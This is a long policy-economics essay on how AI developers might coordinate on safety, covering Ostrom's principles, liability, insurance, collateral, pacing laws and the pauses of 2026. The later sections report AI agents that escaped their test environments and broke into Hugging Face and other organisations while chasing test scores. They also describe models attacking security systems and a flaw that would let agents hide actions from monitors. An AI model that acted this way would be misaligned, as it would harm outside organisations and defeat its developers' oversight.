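Ostrom's principles describe institutions. Askell and colleagues start from payoffs and ask what makes a firm willing to develop responsibly if its rivals do. In the earlier table of two developers with a penalty of 3, a developer chose care only if it thought its rival at least 50% likely to do the same. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make care more attractive. The first, high trust, is a matter of raising that estimate above the threshold. The other four lower the threshold, and in the example each of these changes brings it down from 50% to 33%:

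- Shared upside: both firms earn $1 billion more when both are careful.
- Low exposure: a firm that is careful alone earns $0.5 billion more.
- Low advantage: a firm that speeds past a careful rival earns $1 billion less.
- Shared downside: both firms earn $0.5 billion less when both speed.

With all four changes together, a developer would choose care if it saw any chance at all that its rival would.

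Several of Ostrom's principles help produce these conditions. Monitoring raises trust, and penalties reduce both the advantage of cheating and the rewards of racing. Askell and colleagues warn that firms may mistake an innocent error for a betrayal, retaliate, and gradually lose trust in each other. Graduated penalties can help prevent this by leaving room for some forgiveness.

Ostrom pays less attention to low exposure, perhaps because a villager who obeyed the rules alone lost only some firewood, not the whole farm. In AI, it may be the hardest condition to meet. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A careful rival that believes such a promise can worry less about being overtaken. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress makes a repeated game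 more like a single round, with no time to earn or lose trust.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, is the closest thing frontier developers have to a village assembly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as tricks that get past their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate models; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks and acting without supervision. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared collections of tricks for getting past safeguards, along with better safety procedures, and that this has informed guidance on reducing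 biological and cyber risks. The Forum also planned to try sharing information with developers that aren't members.

Participation is voluntary, and the update mentions neither inspections of members nor penalties. Member companies Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have confirmed that AI agents escaped their test environments, according to Fladgate. The agreement lets members warn each other about such failures but gives them no way to find out what another member has not disclosed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a government workshop, distinguishes this kind of continuing exchange from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a public authority.

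Sharing information succeeds because members give up so little by doing it. A trick that defeats one model often works on others, so a member that reports it loses almost nothing and can expect useful warnings in return. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have also used the Forum to share information about rivals that train cheap imitations on their models' answers, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. They have a direct commercial interest in doing so. Members could also exclude a firm that took warnings and gave none, which would be an easy penalty to impose for that offence. A firm that slows down gives up more, because its rivals gain time as well as information.

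Voluntary programmes without penalties have a poor record. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme, had no real sanctions in its early years, and King and Lenox (2000) found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than firms outside it. A firm with a bad record may join such a scheme to improve its reputation.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a stronger arrangement, a standards body modelled on FINRA, the American regulator of brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch their body by early 2027 without government oversight.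 *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that they had first wanted federal oversight.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. That would fill some of the gaps in monitoring. But its founders had not settled who would belong, and they did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models at first. Brokers obey FINRA because they cannot do business with the public unless they belong to it. An AI developer that disliked a ruling could leave the planned body unless governments or large customers insisted on membership.

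### Who pays for the guards

Monitoring and punishment are themselves public goods. Suppose one of five developers skips its safety tests, and the added danger costs each of the other four an expected $1 billion. Any of the four could force it to stop by refusing to sell it computing power, at a cost of $2 billion in lost business. The four together would gain $4 billion, but the one that acted would pay $2 billion to gain $1 billion, so each waits for another to act. If they agree to split the cost, they need a way to punish members who don't pay their share, and each again has a reason to leave the punishing to others. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

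In theory, the villages Ostrom studied should never have enforced their rules, because each villager could leave enforcement to others. Some people do punish cheats at their own expense, and many cooperate as long as others do, but lasting institutions also give people a personal incentive to enforce the rules. In Japanese villages, the detectives who guarded the commons kept the saké they collected from rule-breakers. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred people from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and the official who enforced it kept half of the fines. Where farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next in line has a strong reason to check that the one before him stops on time.

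AI developers could copy some of these arrangements. An industry body could charge its members a fee to pay for inspectors, or give an evaluator part of the fine whenever it proved a breach. Under Musk's proposal, a company testing a rival's model would have its own motive for finding faults, like the next farmer in line. Without such arrangements, monitoring stays underfunded. 李 reports that some planners of the new standards body doubt whether the American government's testing centre has enough resources for increasingly complex models.

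To get around the reluctance to punish, Mengesha suggests that developers put up a bond in advance, which they would lose if they failed to act when an agreed warning sign appeared. Nobody would then have to start a damaging fight after the breach. If a developer would save $3 billion by ignoring the warning sign and had a 50% chance of being caught, the bond would have to exceed $6 billion to make compliance worthwhile. An independent party would have to hold the money and decide whether the warning sign had appeared, and a selfish developer would agree to this only if its rivals had to put up bonds as well.

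## Rules that make safety pay, and who would enact them

A developer would post a bond only if its rivals did too, and a law could require them all to do so. A law can also go further than an agreement between developers by charging them for harm to people outside the industry.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

In the United States, someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning it took less care than a reasonable firm would. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this standard is too lenient on developers. He proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

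Suppose a $2 million safeguard would prevent an average of $4 million of harm to outsiders. If victims can prove negligence in only three cases out of ten, because there is no agreed standard of reasonable care for such a new technology, the safeguard saves the developer an average of $1.2 million in damages, and a self-interested developer won't buy it. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove negligence, so the safeguard saves the developer the full $4 million and the developer will buy it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals, which are already subject to strict liability.

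Strict liability does little to prevent harm that a firm could never afford to pay for. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. In the earlier example, a firm worth $1 trillion could cause a $20 trillion disaster, and it spent $3.2 billion on safety, which left a 0.2% chance of one. If the law made the firm buy $4 trillion of cover, and the insurer based the premium on how safe the firm's systems were, the firm would act as if it had $5 trillion to lose. It would then spend $6.4 billion on safety, which would reduce the chance to 0.04%.

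This works only if the insurer can tell how safe the systems are. If it charged every developer the same premium, safety work would not make the insurance cheaper, and the firm would go back to spending $3.2 billion. Insurers may also refuse to sell so much cover, as Anthropic has warned its investors. Compulsory insurance would then amount to a ban until the developer found an insurer. A legislature that didn't want a ban would have to require less cover, and would get less safety.

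### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil addresses the problem that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes whose victims nobody could compensate. He proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer was risking such a catastrophe, so that the developer pays for the risk before the catastrophe happens.

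Suppose a weakness in a developer's AI agents has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that costs its victims $100 million, and a 0.01% chance of causing the $20 trillion disaster. On average, the accidents would cost $2 million a year and the disaster $2 billion. If courts awarded an extra $100 billion in punitive damages for each accident, the developer would expect to pay another $2 billion a year, equal to the expected cost of the disaster. Fixing the weakness would then be worth as much to the developer as to the world.

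The method depends on smaller accidents being much more common than disasters. A firm worth $1 trillion can't pay more than that for an accident, so in this example smaller accidents must be at least 20 times as likely as the disaster. If no smaller accident comes first, the firm pays nothing before the disaster. Weil concedes this and writes that he doesn't know of any politically viable policy that would do much about dangers that come without smaller accidents.

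American courts would also have to change their practice. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would seldom be constitutional, but in the example they would have to be a thousand times the compensation. At nine times, the developer would expect to pay only $18 million a year.

Very large damages also give a developer a reason to hide its accidents, or to train away small visible failures without fixing the underlying fault. A reader of Weil's post worried about discouraging early warnings. Weil answered that he would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. A court would need considerable technical knowledge to judge that.

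Lawyers disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think it should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others. One clear advantage of liability over regulation is that officials don't need to know in advance which precautions are best. But it depends on courts still functioning after the harm.

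### Money paid before deployment

No courts, victims or firms would remain after an extinction, so Tan proposes that developers hand over money before deploying AGI. A developer would either pay a large sum into an account controlled by an independent custodian or arrange a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a specified event occurs. The event would be deployment without an independent safety certificate, so the regulator could keep the money whether or not a disaster followed.

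Tan calculates how large the sum must be. In the earlier example, deployment cost $200 billion, the system had an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each of two players $10 trillion. Each wanted to deploy first if the system was worth more than $250 billion. The two together would gain from deployment only if it was worth more than $5.25 trillion, because the expected loss from disaster is $2 trillion for each of them. If the player that deploys an unsafe system must also pay a private liability, P, its threshold becomes

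[I + (1 − π)P] / π,

where I is the cost of deploying and π the chance that the system is safe. The threshold reaches $5.25 trillion when P is $20 trillion. In general P must be 2D, the combined loss of both players, so Tan calls this the double liability rule.

The formula assumes that a developer loses the money only if its system fails. Under Tan's proposed trigger, a developer that deploys without a certificate loses it for certain, so a smaller sum has the same effect:

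| Money at stake | Deploys above this value if it pays only when the system fails | Deploys above this value if it pays whenever it has no certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $250 billion | $250 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| $4 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $5.25 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $5.25 trillion | $25.25 trillion |

Even $4 trillion is about twice what Anthropic was worth when its shares began trading. Tan accepts that nobody could post the full amount for a global catastrophe, but argues that any amount helps because each extra dollar raises the threshold.

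Tan also thinks some deterrence survives even for extinction. A developer about to deploy can't tell how likely a survivable failure is compared with a fatal one, and both come from the same fault, so the precautions it takes to keep its money also protect against extinction. This is plausible for faults that show up in tests, but the argument fails for a system that behaves well in every test and misbehaves only when it can no longer be stopped, because the developer would still be certified and get its money back.

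The threat of losing money may also fail to deter a developer that expects to dominate everyone else. If it values that position at $10 trillion and has an 80% chance of getting it safely, the attempt is worth forfeiting $1 trillion. Tan concludes that a law must also make winning less valuable.

### Sharing the winner's prize

If the player that comes second receives a share S of the value, coming second is less frightening. In Tan's model nobody deploys too early once S is at least

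(1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D].

In the example, the necessary share is about 48%. It has to be this large because the winner's extra earnings are the only reason to hurry, and they must shrink until they just cover the $200 billion cost of deploying. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the share would have to be 49.8%. Tan suggests setting it a little too high, since a needless delay does less harm than a disaster.

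Equal rivals might well agree to an even split, because each is as likely to lose as to win. A player sure of winning would give up half of everything by agreeing, so the best time to make such a deal is before anyone has a clear lead.

The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied sends the money to good causes instead. Firms in their model gained from giving away half the prize, but the calculation assumed that they minded donating it only a fifth as much as losing it in a disaster. On that assumption, they should give away the whole prize. With nothing left to race for, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to zero and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.8. But if the firms don't care about the causes at all, donating half the prize halves the value of winning without changing the risk or giving the losers anything, so each firm's expected payoff falls to 0.08. Purely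 selfish firms would therefore reject this clause, though they would sign one that paid the losers.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that a firm risks nothing by signing first. They also find that firms seldom want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead.

### Audits and certificates

Tan's collateral rule requires someone who can certify that a system is safe. Audits also make the other rules work better, because when a developer's shortcuts are on record, a court can more easily find the developer at fault and an insurer can set premiums to reflect them.

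An audit changes a selfish developer's choice most if a regulator can act on the result. Suppose a new model would earn $2 billion a month. If a regulator can block it for three months after a failed audit, failing costs the developer $6 billion, so it has a reason to do the safety work early. If the regulator can't block the model, a bad report only embarrasses the developer and perhaps loses it a few customers.

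*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes using legal protection to attract developers to certification. The government would license several private bodies to certify developers that met a high standard of care. Certified developers could not be sued for injuries or losses that customers caused by misusing their models. For example, a firm that expected such lawsuits to cost it $300 million a year would save money by spending $200 million a year on certification.

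Ball's offer appeals only to firms that risk being held liable in court, so it depends on the liability that it would partly remove. Developers may also look for the most lenient certifier, so Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Certified developers would still be liable when their own systems, rather than their customers, caused the harm.

Auditors have interests too. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from one client has a reason not to upset it, whatever its staff intend. A law could require the regulator to choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers.

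### Why firms might ask for limits

Firms trapped in a race can gain from rules that bind all of them. In the two-developer table in the first section, a law that punished speed heavily enough would leave each developer $1 billion better off, so each would accept up to $1 billion of costs to get it.

Several developers and many of their staff have asked for such limits. Fudenberg and Koh report that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. The same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators with employee-level access, then common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with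 authoritarian governments. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

Altman and Musk backed him in public, Musk with a three-word reply, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The gap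 between the wait Amodei proposes for everyone and the one Anthropic has adopted alone gives a rough idea of how much competition limits restraint.

Competition law makes it risky for firms to agree on a common pace by themselves. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, concludes that existing exemptions give only partial protection, so companies need the government's involvement. So even self-interested firms that trusted each other completely would need help from officials.

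A selfish industry should ask for speed limits on AI development, which protect each firm from its rivals, but only for those that serve its own profits and safety. It should resist strict liability, which makes firms compensate third parties. Amodei goes further than that, since Diario TI reports that he wants no exemption from civil liability.

### The charge of self-protection

Critics see a simpler motive, which is to gain government protection for profits. Economists call this rent-seeking. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who both warned in 2026 that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative argues that burdensome rules would crush young companies and might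 hurt open models, which compete with Anthropic's. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

The effect on newcomers depends on how lawmakers write the rules. An audit that cost every developer $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a firm with $50 billion in sales and 25% of the revenue of one with $200 million. Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, according to Diario TI. That would remove most of the burden, but companies already at the frontier would keep an advantage, because a rule that stops anyone from training a model beyond a certain level also stops challengers from overtaking them.

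Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published the plan, Parekh reports, so investors did not treat it as a threat to the company. They may have expected the rules to protect Anthropic, or thought that Congress would never pass them.

Other details fit the charge less well. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also reads him as opposing any broad override of state laws. A company that wanted only protection would prefer one lenient national law that replaced the state laws.

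A rule can be good even if firms support it for selfish reasons. If limits on the speed of development raise the leading firms' profits and also halve the chance of disaster, the public may gain from them. It would gain more if the same law also imposed liability and let new firms qualify, but firms that ask for the limits are unlikely to press for both.

### The law in December 2026

Existing rules raise the cost of neglecting safety by very different amounts. The last column compares the highest fine with the sales of a developer that earns $50 billion a year:

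| Rule | Main duties | Highest fine | Share of a year's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier-AI law, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 0.006% |
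| European Union rules for the most capable general-purpose models, with fines since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | 0% |

The firm in the second section's example would have lost about $4 billion by raising its safety spending to the social optimum, so a $1 million fine hardly affects its choice. The American state laws also let each developer write its own safety plan, so a firm that published a modest plan and followed it would not be fined. The laws' main effect is to make accidents harder to hide from customers, courts and rivals, because developers must report them.

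The European fine could reach $1.5 billion for the same developer, so a firm that could save $200 million by skipping a required test would run the test if it saw more than about a 13% chance of paying the full amount. The fine would not persuade a firm to give up several billion dollars, but the European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model. If the model earned $10 billion a year in Europe, each month off the market would cost over $800 million.

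Europe is also moving towards strict liability. From 9 December 2026, member states must apply a directive that makes the producers of defective software, including AI, liable to individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, without proof of negligence. Victims still have to show that the product was defective, and the directive does nothing about a firm that can't pay.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump. It has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would lose only some reputation and goodwill with the government. Amodei credits the accord with encouraging the whole industry to accept outside evaluators.

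The American fines are small partly because governors rejected larger ones. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have fined a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model if a first violation caused serious harm. For a model that took $500 million of computing, the maximum would have been $50 million. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, after obtaining amendments, said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and a year later signed the present law. New York's legislature set fines of $10 million and $30 million in 2025, and Governor Hochul had them cut to $1 million and $3 million before she signed the bill.

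Money has also gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised by backers including Horowitz's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It soon announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the New York law. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in 2026. Horowitz therefore has his own interests in this debate, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules after its president had helped fund a campaign against state ones. A company could support a single national law because it wants fewer state laws or because it fears disaster.

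### Who would enact more

Amodei's proposal needs the support of Congress and a president. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected the slowdown, and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. A law that slows only American firms eases the race among them but also shrinks their lead over China. Amodei would protect that lead with controls on chip exports, which gives American politicians a selfish reason to accept the law and China a reason to distrust it.

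Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than Amodei. They have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The leading developers have no commercial reason to support the bill because it would ban what they are racing to build. Its supporters have to rely on voters, each of whom has little to gain from campaigning.

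A frightening accident could change that, but Tan argues that such a warning shot slows a race only if it is severe enough to make governments impose liability or prize-sharing. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed developers, and the federal government responded with the voluntary accord. By December, Congress had enacted neither liability nor prize-sharing.

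## What developers have spent and when they have held back

Developers' behaviour can be used to test these mechanisms. If firms hold back mainly to avoid their own losses, they should pause after incidents that harm them and resume once they have fixed what failed. If competition drives their decisions, they should weaken their safety promises when rivals are close. If they fear a shared catastrophe, rivals should slow down when one firm does.

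The evidence comes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In 2026, models from all of these firms except xAI broke into other organisations' computers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### What is known about spending

None of the five firms publishes a full account of its safety spending, and the few public figures measure different things. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. If that activity used 30% of OpenAI's computing power, the monitors would need another 6%. The monitors look for break-ins, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, all of which would hurt OpenAI as well as outsiders, so a purely self-interested firm could choose to run them.

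Anthropic has disclosed staffing figures. From early April 2026, about 150 of its product engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy, Gizmodo reports. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. These figures do not show how many people already worked on safety, or how many of the reassigned staff study rare disasters rather than everyday security.

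There are no comparable public figures for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The nearest common measure is the AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade developers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade.

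The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) do not measure spending. They cover governance and openness as well as technical work, so a firm can improve its grade by publishing a better policy. The index's stated purpose is to create reputational pressure to offset competition that may reward profit over safety. Meta's grade rose and xAI's fell in the same edition, which suggests that this pressure affects firms very differently.

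The three highest-scoring firms are also among the strongest developers. That fits the race models in which a leader takes more care than a rival trying to catch up. But a rich firm can more easily afford staff to test models and write policies.

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on research into controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do the work. Less than a year later, the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

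About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the promised computing power and repeatedly turned down requests for chips. Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker report that the team received only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. OpenAI has since said that the pledge covered AI safety in general, not one team, but it has not published a total, so outsiders cannot check whether it kept the broader promise.

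The promise was also vague. Quartz reports that one person told Fortune OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20% a year or 5% a year for four years. Because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had already secured, the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and tripled its total every year, five units a year would fall from 5% of the total to 0.2% by the fourth year, and 20 units a year would fall from 20% to 0.7%.

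Competition explains the outcome well. Chips used for safety experiments cannot also train the next product, and OpenAI's rivals were trying to match ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff could see that the safety team lacked chips, though customers could not, and the company lost two prominent researchers. In principle, a firm funds safety work to keep researchers who care about it, but here that motive was too weak to protect the team's share of chips.

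### Promises to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it removed that promise in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

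A player in Tan's race reasons the same way, expecting the rival to deploy whatever happens. The reasoning may be sincere, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling. A promise that applies only to a firm with a large lead does little to restrain firms in a close race, which is when models by Armstrong and colleagues and others predict the most danger.

The experts behind the safety index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) adds that all four firms had once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

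These changes are the best evidence that competition weakens safety promises, though they may have another cause. While models are harmless, a firm gives up nothing by promising to pause before building dangerous ones. By 2026 models were capable enough that firms might soon have had to pause, and even a firm without rivals might have regretted the promise. But a firm with rivals loses much more by pausing.

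A firm that withdraws a promise may still pause. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so within months.

### The pauses of 2026

The table covers the main cases of restraint in 2026. OpenAI described its pauses as costly, and Anthropic said the same of its November delay, but neither company gave a figure.

| Developer | What it held back | Trigger | Length | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Some training, and the Astra model | Break-in at Hugging Face, then Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks for the latest models, until 28 August for the largest run | Anthropic paused some work after its own break-ins |
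| Anthropic, July and August | Outside cyber tests and riskier training | Break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks for the riskier training | OpenAI had its own pause |
| Meta, announced by September | A Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Not published | No known response |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet | 11 days | No known matching pause |
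| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Not published | No known response |
| Anthropic, November | Training of its next generation of models | No incident | At least six weeks | OpenAI proposed common standards |

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July, during a test of hacking skill, and broke into Hugging Face and four other services. They were trying to raise their score on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

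OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have crossed its safety policy's "Critical" threshold, which covers models that can attack well-defended systems without human help. A significant number of Astra's workloads stayed on hold until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

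Some of this work also improved the product. OpenAI tested whether its models, when given a hard hacking task, would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test itself, and part of Astra's improvement came from work that began long before July. But obedient agents are easier to sell, so a developer that cared only about sales would have paid for some of this work too.

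After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, KTVU reports. The company then stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says that most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better automatic monitor.

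Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. Fear of private losses can lead a firm to guard only against dangers it knows about, and both companies learned of this one from accidents.

Meta's Muse model reached the internet and broke into another company because of a configuration error during a security test in August, KTVU reports. In September Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Google disclosed that month that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. KTVU mentions no pause at Google or xAI. It is unclear when Google learned of the break-ins. An incident that outsiders don't know about does much less damage to a firm's reputation,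 so it gives a self-interested firm less reason to pause.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and using them internally, and had teams of agents try to break out of its repaired systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and ways to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

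The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and the research group Redwood Research had meanwhile found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all those that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

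The September incident did far less harm than the July one, but OpenAI's response covered more of its work. The model had escaped despite weeks of improvements meant to prevent escapes, which raised the losses OpenAI could expect from another one. A firm concerned only with its own losses would react to such a warning, so its restraint need not be proportional to the harm already done.

On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic's next model would start pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, in January rather than November. The company would use the time to protect its model files from theft and to improve alignment. This delay is harder to explain by private losses, because Amodei says no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it.

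Mathur reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. It also continued smaller experiments during the delay, which would make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

### Whether rivals returned the restraint

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped in the summer, but each firm was reacting to its own break-ins. On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. OpenAI could hardly have been responding to Anthropic's pause, since it learned of the pause after most of it was over. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, cooperation depends on firms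 seeing each other's choices in time to react.

OpenAI described the same problem in *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's announcement. The company says it paused in September "at a real competitive cost" and often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

It proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. It also said it would publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, so that developers could compare their pace. It announced no delay of its own. Rivals had little time to respond before December, so the lack of a matching delay is weak evidence that none will follow.

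Both firms say they would slow down together. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the petition for pacing, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear reaction and said survival required coordination.

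The two companies disagreed more in June, before the break-ins. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, while OpenAI said democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Developers have made more progress on inspection than on pausing together. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, and METR and Redwood Research have examined OpenAI's internal systems. A firm gives up much less by letting an evaluator in than by stopping a training run. Inspection also provides some of the information firms would need before they could trust each other to stop, so in a coordination game, we would expect it to come first.

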